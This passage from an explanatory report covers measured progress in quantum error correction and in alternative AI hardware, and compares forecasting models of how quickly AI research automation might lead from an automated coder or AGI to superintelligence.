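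Zhao and colleagues mention next-word prediction as something a machine might learn from a stream of examples, but their theorems don't cover it. Their film-review classifier uses a flat boundary to separate positive reviews from negative ones, based on which words each review contains. A language model has to represent word order, context and meaning, which takes many nonlinear layers. Developers already train language models on a stream, feeding in text in batches without storing it in the model. Most of a trained model's memory holds its weights, so a quantum memory advantage would change AI if a few hundred logical qubits could replace billions of weights in a nonlinear model. Nobody has proved or tested that.

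## Measurements and cost estimates: quantum and other new hardware

Most of the quantum algorithms described so far need logical qubits that stay reliable through thousands to billions of operations. Laboratories have shown that error correction works roughly as theory predicts, but only on machines that can hold a few well-protected logical qubits.

### Error correction on real machines

The most widely used error-correction method, the surface code, spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of physical qubits. About half of them hold the data, and the rest repeatedly check groups of neighbouring data qubits for signs of error. A decoder program on an ordinary computer then uses these checks to work out which errors occurred.

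A grid of distance $d$ has $2d^2-1$ physical qubits. If the physical error rate $p$ is below the threshold $p_{\text{thr}}$, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{thr}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

Each increase of two in the distance therefore divides the logical error rate by $p_{\text{thr}}/p$. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's researchers measured a factor of 2.14 for each step from distance 3 to 5 to 7 on Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits. At distance 7, the logical error rate was 0.143% per cycle of checks, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it.

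Many applications need error rates below $10^{-10}$. If the factor stayed at 2.14, reaching that rate would take 22 more steps, to distance 51, and each logical qubit would need 5,201 physical qubits. According to the formula, halving the physical error rate would reduce this to about 1,500. Small improvements in accuracy have a large effect because they compound at every step. Aaronson therefore advised listeners of Clearer Thinking's *Separating quantum computing hype from reality* (2024) to watch the accuracy of two-qubit operations rather than the number of qubits.

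The Google team also looked for rare errors using a simpler code, which protects against only one type of error at a time but reaches much lower error rates. In 5.5 hours, they saw six bursts of errors, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. These bursts kept the error rate from falling below about $10^{-10}$, however large the code. An earlier chip had a different kind of burst about every ten seconds, which better components mostly eliminated. The team did not know what caused the new bursts.

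Other codes need fewer qubits. Bravyi and Cross (2023), in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory*, described an IBM design that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, assuming a physical error rate of 0.1%. They estimated that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 for the same protection. The IBM design is harder to wire because some of the connected qubits are far apart on the chip.

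Quantinuum's machines use charged atoms as qubits, which are slower than superconducting circuits but more accurate. In October 2026, Quantinuum (2026) announced a logical error rate of five in a million on its Helios computer, with errors falling by a factor of 12 at each step up in code distance. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) explains that the five-in-a-million rate is for storing a logical qubit through one cycle. A simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000.

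Helios has 98 physical qubits, and the code used up to 37 for each logical qubit, so only two logical qubits fit on the machine. Jacobs reports in *Quantinuum unveils Helios, claims a massive leap toward practical quantum computing* that Quantinuum advertised 48 logical qubits at launch. Both counts can be right, but a code that uses two physical qubits per logical qubit protects each logical qubit much less, so a count means little without the error rate.

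The company projects that 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion, which is consistent with its measurements. Six more twelvefold reductions would bring the error rate to about 1.7 in a trillion, with 271 physical qubits per logical one. But nobody has tested the code beyond distance 7, and Willow's error bursts appeared only when other errors had become very rare.

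### From storage to computation

Storing a qubit is easier than computing with it. Error-correcting codes allow some operations directly, but each of the others uses up a prepared "magic state", so a long program needs a steady supply of them. Exame's *Google reduz erros em etapa-chave da computação quântica* (2026) reports that Google cut the errors in preparing these states on Willow by a factor of about 40, to roughly one in 10,000. The method checks each state and discards any that look faulty, and only 8% of the attempts passed.

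Progress on these harder operations is a better guide to usefulness than memory records. In a release about a new research platform, IBM (2026) reported that its best experiments used up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. The table compares these figures with published goals. The Starling figures come from Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra* and the Apollo figures from Computer Weekly's *Revised roadmap projects quantum advantage by 2029*.

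| Machine or goal | Logical qubits | Operations | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's experiments so far | Up to 70 | 438 hard ones | 2026 |
| US Department of Energy target | 100 | 100,000 hard ones | Late 2028 |
| IBM's Starling | 200 | 100 million | 2029 |
| Quantinuum's Apollo | Hundreds | Millions | 2029 |

The operation counts are not fully comparable, because the two companies' plans also count operations that are not hard. But the Energy Department's target alone requires about 230 times as many hard operations as IBM has run.

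IBM also sells access to machines without full error correction. Its current Nighthawk processor runs circuits of more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits, and IBM (2026) plans a 1,040-qubit system for 2027. IBM's customers report speed-ups of up to 19 times over older IBM quantum processors, including 15 times for a machine-learning task on energy grids. These results don't show that Nighthawk is faster than an ordinary computer.

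TechSpot reported in October 2025 (*Google claims quantum breakthrough as Willow chip runs algorithm 13,000× faster*) that Google's Willow chip ran an algorithm called Quantum Echoes 13,000 times faster than a supercomputer could. The chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. Google compared about two hours on Willow with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer.

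The 3.2-year figure for Frontier is an estimate based on the best classical method that Google's researchers tried. In 2019 they made a similar estimate, that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match their Sycamore chip, but in 2022 Feng Pan and colleagues did the task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. Quantum Echoes improves on the 2019 task because its result is a number that another quantum computer could check. Google also used the method to study two molecules, but that demonstration was small enough for ordinary computers to simulate.

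### What is imminent and what is hype

The most demanding well-studied use of quantum computers is breaking RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of factoring. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. He assumed the same error rate and clock speed as before, so the reduction in qubits came from better algorithms and error correction. A machine with a million qubits would still have nearly 10,000 times as many as Willow.

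In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson wrote at the end of 2025 that the year's hardware results had made him take company roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. Several kinds of hardware had passed 99.9% accuracy in two-qubit operations. He declined to predict a year, and warned that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it would take to break encryption, if they had not already. Published estimates may therefore lag behind the best private ones.

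He was much less hopeful about how useful the machines would be. His list of known uses had barely changed in 25 years: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking encryption, and eventually some modest gains in optimisation and machine learning. He accused some companies of misleading investors and governments, citing IonQ's claim that quantum computers won't hallucinate because they are deterministic. The claim is wrong because the outcomes of quantum measurements are generally random, and it is also unclear what hallucination would mean for a quantum computer.

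The mathematician Gil Kalai doubts that large quantum computers are possible, because he expects errors in entangled systems to be correlated in ways that defeat error correction. Aaronson thinks each new experiment makes Kalai less likely to be right. But in a comment on the post, Gidney pointed out that current experiments are a weak test, because ordinary errors are still common enough to hide unexpected ones. He would consider the sceptics proven wrong if basic logical operations reached an error rate of about one in a trillion, and he gives more than a 90% chance that some group will achieve this before 2030.

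Others doubt the schedule or the uses rather than the physics. In a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, Oskar Painter of Amazon's quantum programme said a machine running billions of operations on thousands of qubits was "at least a decade out". The dates in the roadmaps are earlier, though their first machines would be smaller than the one he described. In the same article, Matthias Troyer, who leads Microsoft's quantum work, said that many proposed uses have turned out not to work.

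### When a quadratic speed-up pays

Many of the uses Troyer had in mind rely on a quadratic speed-up, like that of Grover's search. Such an algorithm needs far fewer steps than a classical one, but each step takes much longer on an error-corrected quantum computer. The quantum computer is faster only if the problem is large enough for the reduction in steps to outweigh the extra time per step.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) calculates when that happens. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes $M$ calls to a subroutine, each taking time $t_Q$, while the classical algorithm makes $M^2$ calls, each taking $t_C$. The two take the same time when $M = t_Q/t_C$, and that time is $t_Q^2/t_C$. Because $t_Q$ is squared, a quantum clock ten times slower makes this break-even time a hundred times longer.

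A Toffoli gate, the usual building block for logic on a quantum computer, takes an estimated 170 microseconds with the surface code, so a very simple subroutine of 100 such gates takes 17 milliseconds. A single classical processor core does the same job in at most 33 nanoseconds. At these speeds, the quantum computer catches up with the single core after 2.4 hours. But most of these problems are easy to divide among many processors. The table shows how the catch-up time depends on how much parallel computing speeds up the classical side.

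| Quantum speed-up | One core | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

Cubic and quartic speed-ups, where the classical algorithm needs $M^3$ or $M^4$ calls, look far better than quadratic ones, but few known algorithms achieve them. For a real optimisation method with a quadratic speed-up, the break-even point against a single classical core was a run time of 320 days.

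Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached a similar conclusion with assumptions that favour the quantum computer. They compared one graphics chip, similar to Nvidia's A100 of 2020, with a hypothetical machine of 10,000 logical qubits that takes 10 microseconds per logical operation. For the quantum computer to beat the chip within about two weeks with a quadratic speed-up, each subroutine call could use at most 68 simple logic operations, a fifth of what one 16-bit multiplication needs, and hardly any useful subroutine is that short.

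A worked example makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose that a search has $N$ candidates and one right answer, and make two assumptions:

- A quantum computer takes 10 microseconds per query.
- The classical machines together check $10^{15}$ candidates a second.

The classical search checks half of the candidates on average, and Grover's algorithm makes $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$ queries. They finish together when

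$$\frac{N}{2 \times 10^{15}} = \frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N} \times 10^{-5}$$

This gives $N \approx 2.5 \times 10^{20}$ and a running time of about 34 hours. For a search 100 times smaller, the classical machines need about 21 minutes and the quantum computer needs 3.4 hours. For a search 100 times larger, the classical machines need 143 days and the quantum computer needs 14 days.

Ten microseconds per query is a generous assumption for the quantum computer, because Hoefler and colleagues allow that much time for one logical operation, and checking a candidate takes many. The assumed classical speed is modest. If a check takes 100 simple logic operations, about 20 A100-class chips could reach that speed at their peak. Changing the quantum query time shifts the point where the two machines tie, as follows:

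| Time per quantum query | Candidates at the tie | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | $7 \times 10^{26}$ | 11,000 years |
| 100 microseconds | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ | 143 days |
| 10 microseconds | $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 34 hours |
| 1 microsecond | $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 21 minutes |
| 100 nanoseconds | $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 12 seconds |

The first row uses Babbush and colleagues' time for a 100-gate subroutine. Making each query ten times faster brings the tie 100 times sooner, while using ten times as many classical chips delays it only tenfold. Quantum clock speed is therefore the best thing to improve, but the most accurate machines are not the fastest. Babbush and colleagues expected trapped-ion computers to run about 100 times slower than superconducting ones, which would make the tie come 10,000 times later. Splitting a Grover search among 100 quantum computers makes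 it finish only ten times sooner.

### Training a language model

Training a large model relies heavily on tasks that quantum computers do badly. Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training figures are public, has 405 billion weights. Training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, mostly matrix multiplications. The estimates below apply Hoefler and colleagues' speeds to those figures.

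| Job | One A100-class chip | Imaginary quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the training text once | 27 seconds | 3 days |
| Read all the weights once | 0.65 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Do the arithmetic for the whole run | 3,100 years | 57 trillion years |

The text is not much of an obstacle. Moving the weights is a bigger one, because training updates them about a million times, and reading them that often would take the quantum computer more than 200 years. The arithmetic is infeasible even if it is divided among many quantum computers. Meta could finish in months by using as many as 16,000 chips, each faster than an A100, but no realistic number of quantum computers could match that speed.

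To help with training, a quantum computer would therefore need a different algorithm, one that takes vastly fewer steps and doesn't keep moving large amounts of data in and out. Doing the same multiplications on a quantum computer wouldn't help. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit heavy calculations on small amounts of data, such as the behaviour of a molecule. They think many current proposals for machine-learning training, which offer only quadratic speed-ups, are likely dead ends.

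### Chips that imitate brains or use light, currents and noise

Other new chips are designed to do AI computations with less energy. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy moving weights between memory and arithmetic units, and most of the alternatives try to avoid this. Nearly all the published measurements come from the chips' developers or academics working with them, because few other people have the chips. The figures below are therefore provisional.

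Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain, place memory next to the processing units. In many designs, artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses and use little energy when nothing changes. In a 2025 test, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million weights on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. It produced up to three times as much text per second as a conventional model on a small graphics processor, using half the energy. One of the researchers worked at Intel and the others at universities, so the test was partly independent.

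IBM reports a larger gain for NorthPole, a digital chip that copies the brain's layout but not its pulses. In IBM's own tests, 16 NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights using about 73 times less energy than the fastest graphics processor in the comparison. They also responded about 47 times faster than the most energy-efficient one. Each chip holds only 224 megabytes, though, so a model with hundreds of billions of weights would need thousands of them. NorthPole also can't train models, only run them. With pulse-based chips, developers usually have to redesign a model before it will run.

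Photonic chips calculate with light. Components that weaken a beam or shift its phase multiply the signal by a weight, and combining beams adds the results. The calculation takes little longer than light takes to cross the chip. In *Nature* in 2025, researchers at the company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks, including the language model BERT, with nearly the accuracy of ordinary hardware. It performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts.

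That is 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, about the same as an A100, so this processor showed that photonic computing can be accurate but not that it saves energy. University prototypes are fast but very small. Saumil Bandyopadhyay and colleagues at MIT built a chip with 132 adjustable parameters that classified vowel sounds in less than half a nanosecond. Light is hard to store, so the weights and results have to pass between optical and electronic parts, and converting them uses up much of the energy saved. Optical components are also far larger than transistors.

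Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a shared wire add up, so the memory can multiply matrices without moving the weights. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million weights on five such chips, with nearly the accuracy of software. The chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, about 16 times as many as an A100, although the A100 calculates more precisely.

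A 2025 study led by researchers in Jülich, Germany, estimates that analogue memory could cut the energy used by attention, the step in which a language model relates words to each other, by a factor of up to 10,000. That figure comes from simulated circuits and covers only one part of the model. Real memory cells are noisy, and their conductance drifts. Converting currents back into digital numbers also takes energy, and training requires many small, exact changes that the cells make poorly.

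Thermodynamic chips use the electrical noise that other chips are designed to suppress. The designer sets up a circuit so that its random fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, and reading the circuit gives a sample from that distribution. Images, for example, can be generated by drawing samples. The company Normal Computing has published results from a circuit board with eight connected units, which drew random samples and inverted an 8 × 8 matrix. Extropic, a competitor, used a model of a future chip to estimate in 2025 that its design could generate small, simple pictures of clothing with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics processor uses. Nobody has run a large language model on this kind of hardware, and today's models would have to be rebuilt around sampling to benefit from it.

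The gains on real chips thus range from none to about 70 times, and the thousandfold figures are all projections. Any advantage would also shrink as ordinary chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, so a tenfold advantage would disappear in about seven years if the new chip did not improve. A chip that speeds up only matrix multiplication also leaves the rest of the work unchanged. If multiplication takes 90% of the energy, eliminating that energy use would reduce the total by a factor of ten at most.

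### AI that helps to build quantum computers

AI already helps quantum engineers, most clearly in decoding. On Willow, a neural-network decoder achieved the error-suppression factor of 2.14, while the best conventional decoder in the same experiment reached 2.04. This small difference compounds as the code grows. Reaching an error rate of $10^{-10}$ would take about 6,050 physical qubits with the conventional decoder and 5,201 with the neural network, about 14% fewer.

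Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI had developed this approach as AlphaQubit. It learned first from simulated errors and then from a real chip's data. In 2024, on data from the older Sycamore chip, it made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional method and 30% fewer than a faster one. But it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting quantum computer, which produces a new set of checks about every microsecond.

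A successor, AlphaQubit 2, largely removed this limit in late 2025. Its developers reported that it decodes each cycle in under a microsecond for surface codes up to distance 11. Quantinuum says its record-setting system includes "tailored AI decoders", but the company's announcement gives no figure for their contribution.

AI can also help design error-correcting codes and quantum programs. In 2024, Jan Olle and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error to discover such codes together with the circuits that prepare them, using up to 25 physical qubits. Another DeepMind system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, rearranges quantum programs to use fewer resource-intensive operations. For one kind of multiplication, it independently found a method similar to a well-known classical shortcut.

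All of these are narrow systems, so quantum computing can benefit from AI before AGI exists. AI currently contributes far more to quantum hardware than the reverse.

### Cheaper computing or a missing algorithm

New hardware could affect the order of steps by running known algorithms more efficiently or by supplying an algorithm that today's systems lack. All the measured gains from neuromorphic, photonic, analogue and thermodynamic chips are gains in efficiency. A chip that runs the same model on a tenth of the energy lets developers train larger models or run more copies, and so may bring AGI and superintelligence closer together in time. But moving a model to such a chip doesn't enable it to learn continually if it couldn't before.

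The line between the two is not sharp, because a cheap enough chip can make a neglected algorithm practical. Researchers knew how to train multilayer neural networks by the 1980s, but the method became dominant in image recognition only after 2012, when a team trained a large network on two gaming graphics cards. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware rather than because they are better. Some pulse-based chips can adjust their connections while they run, so they might suit continual-learning methods that graphics processors handle badly.

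However, researchers can test such methods without the new chips, because a graphics processor can simulate any of the four kinds, though slowly. If a learning rule for pulse-based chips gave a small model good long-term memory, researchers would probably see the effect in simulation.

Quantum computers are different because ordinary machines can't simulate most large quantum circuits. Shor's algorithm is fast on a problem for which no fast classical method is known, but Shor could prove on paper that it would work. Deep learning mostly advanced by experiment, and theory followed later. If there is a useful quantum learning method that needs hundreds of logical qubits and that nobody can analyse on paper, researchers might not discover it until they have the machine. Such a method is hard to rule out, but that isn't evidence that it exists.

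## Growth models and expert forecasts: the step from AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters need more than the order of the steps to predict when each will happen. They pick something they can measure, assume how it grows, and decide what value marks the next step.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple example. It forecasts when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,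 or about 21 months. That would put the automated coder around May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought the result was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months instead of 21.

This extrapolation uses a fixed doubling time. But a better coder speeds up the research that produces the next one, so the doubling time could shrink. Growth models are meant to include this feedback.

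### When growth fades and when it explodes

Let $A$ stand for algorithmic efficiency. If $A$ doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. The simplest growth equation with feedback is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k A^{p}$$

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, $k$ sets the time scale, and $p$ is the strength of the feedback. When $A$ rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about $p$%. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

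| $p$ | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

If $p$ is below 1, progress continues but its percentage growth rate falls. If $p$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1 it is hyperbolic, which means that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, 7.7 years if $p$ is 1.2 and 3.4 years if it is 1.5. The word "singularity" originally referred to that end point. No physical process can reach it, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape long before then, though they consider it unknown where the bend would come.

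Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split $p$ into parts that researchers could in principle measure:

$$p = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The first term covers the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Past discoveries can supply better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas, and in most industries this depletion is strong enough to keep the term below 1. The second term covers the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms raise capability, $C$, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

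Suppose the first term is 0.5, and 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, then $p$ is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and growth fades. If the speedup is 1.2% instead, $p$ is 1.1, and growth accelerates. So a modest difference in how useful AI is to researchers can determine whether growth fades or accelerates.

Many models express the same condition through the return to research, $r$, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady. If effort has to double for efficiency to double, $r$ is 1, and if effort has to quadruple, $r$ is 0.5. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. When $r$ is above 1, that extra effort is more than the next doubling requires, so progress speeds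 up without any new chips or staff, whereas progress slows down when $r$ is below 1.

### Models of the gap

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was an early formal model of the feedback from AI doing AI research. He divided cognitive work, including AI research, into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. His median estimate for that transition was about three years, and he thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. The second step is shorter because AI would already be doing the research by then.

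According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gave a date of 2040 for AGI under his own settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, tracks five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
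|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all of its human researchers as well |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts or better at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

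The group uses "AGI" for the fourth milestone, which requires far more than median human ability. By this definition, AI takes over AI research before AGI exists. But the group calls its conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough", so the model is weak evidence about how narrow a superhuman researcher could be.

In the model, once AI has taken over the coding, the speed of progress depends mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Experiments need computing power, so faster coding alone soon stops helping. If AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after more chips become available.

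Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, explained in an AI Futures Project discussion how sensitive the result is to the model's inputs. With Kokotajlo's estimates, the gap from automated coder to superintelligence was one year. Changing only the estimate of how fast taste improves, from Kokotajlo's to Lifland's lower one, lengthened the gap to 1.75 years. Lifland's overall forecast in December 2025 was a 30% chance that the gap would be under a year and a 60% chance that it would be under three. Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on this gap than on the date of the automated coder.

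In August 2026 the group made its model more realistic by including the time it takes to train a new AI system before a software improvement has any effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the modellers, also allowed for delays from steps that the equations leave out. He gave a 25% chance that these delays would put at least six months between an automated coder and the fourth milestone.

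*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, classifies explosions by which parts of AI development feed back on themselves. In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms on existing chips. In the second type, AI also improves chip technology, and in the third it also expands chip production. Software can change in days, while new chip designs take many months to reach data centres and new factories take years. The software loop is therefore the fastest, but a fixed stock of chips limits it. Adding the slower loops makes an explosion more likely to continue.

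Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the software version in a separate 2025 Forethought paper. They put the return to research at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both fading and accelerating growth. They gave a 60% chance that a software explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

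| Model | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | About 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Probably under a year |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1 year |
| The same, with Lifland's figure for research taste | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 1.75 years |
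| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all software research | No fixed end point | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under a year |

These figures are less consistent than they look, because the models have different starting points. Each starts from AI that can do the specific kinds of work that drive the feedback, not from a system at median human level on most tasks. If AGI means median ability, it could arrive well before a model's starting point or, for a lopsided system, after it.

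### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In December 2025, the group improved its model, which delayed its forecast for automated coding by three to five years, a larger change than any new observation had caused. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved the median forecasts for automated coding earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

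The group also checked its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further, leaving aside any help from AI.

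In November 2026, METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled led to another revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the AI-driven part of the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

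The revision depends mostly on METR's heavily redacted report about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

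The writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can score. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, so the two findings may partly describe different companies.

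### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known general case against explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. He concludes that the claim of sustained hyperbolic growth is extraordinary and that its supporters have not provided enough evidence for it.

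His first point has good support. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But the return to research was still high over the same period. Density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so $r$ was around 5. This shows that $r$ can stay well above 1 even when ideas become much harder to find, and that there was no explosion because chips didn't do the research.

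The point about chess depends partly on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points with each doubling of computing power, but on another scale the same growth could look exponential. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale doesn't affect the strength of the feedback loop, because rescaling capability changes two elasticities in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. The important quantity is how much faster research becomes. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because bottlenecks could lower $p$ just as AI starts to do most of the research.

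Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop is now. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when companies stop adding chips and staff. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

1. The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they use 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The data give about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
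3. The response of research effort to capability. With the other two numbers fixed, one extra ECI point has to raise effective research effort by at least 15%.

At that threshold the loop closes exactly. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which double research effort, which supports another doubling of efficiency.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be growing.

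However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, the return over that stretch was about 15%, right at the threshold. The conclusion also depends on the speed of algorithmic progress, which published estimates put at 2.5 to 10 times a year. With the other assumptions unchanged, the thresholds are as follows.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
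|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a 9% gain would be enough. But the highest estimates cover recent years, when research effort probably grew faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting such growth in research effort would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view seems to fit the evidence better than a confident "not yet".

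METR's later finding about Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic keeps adding chips and the threshold is about whether progress would keep accelerating if it added no more.

Better AI also earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. These economic loops add to the core loop, so acceleration can start even if every loop is too weak on its own. At a 9% return per point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.6, and the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4 for acceleration to start. Nobody has a good estimate of their strength, and they work more slowly than software improvement.

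An acceleration could also start and then stop, for several reasons. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If agents mainly find easy improvements, their contribution will shrink once those run out. Agents may also speed up only part of the work. If training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, reducing that one's cost to zero would only double efficiency, and the acceleration would then stop.

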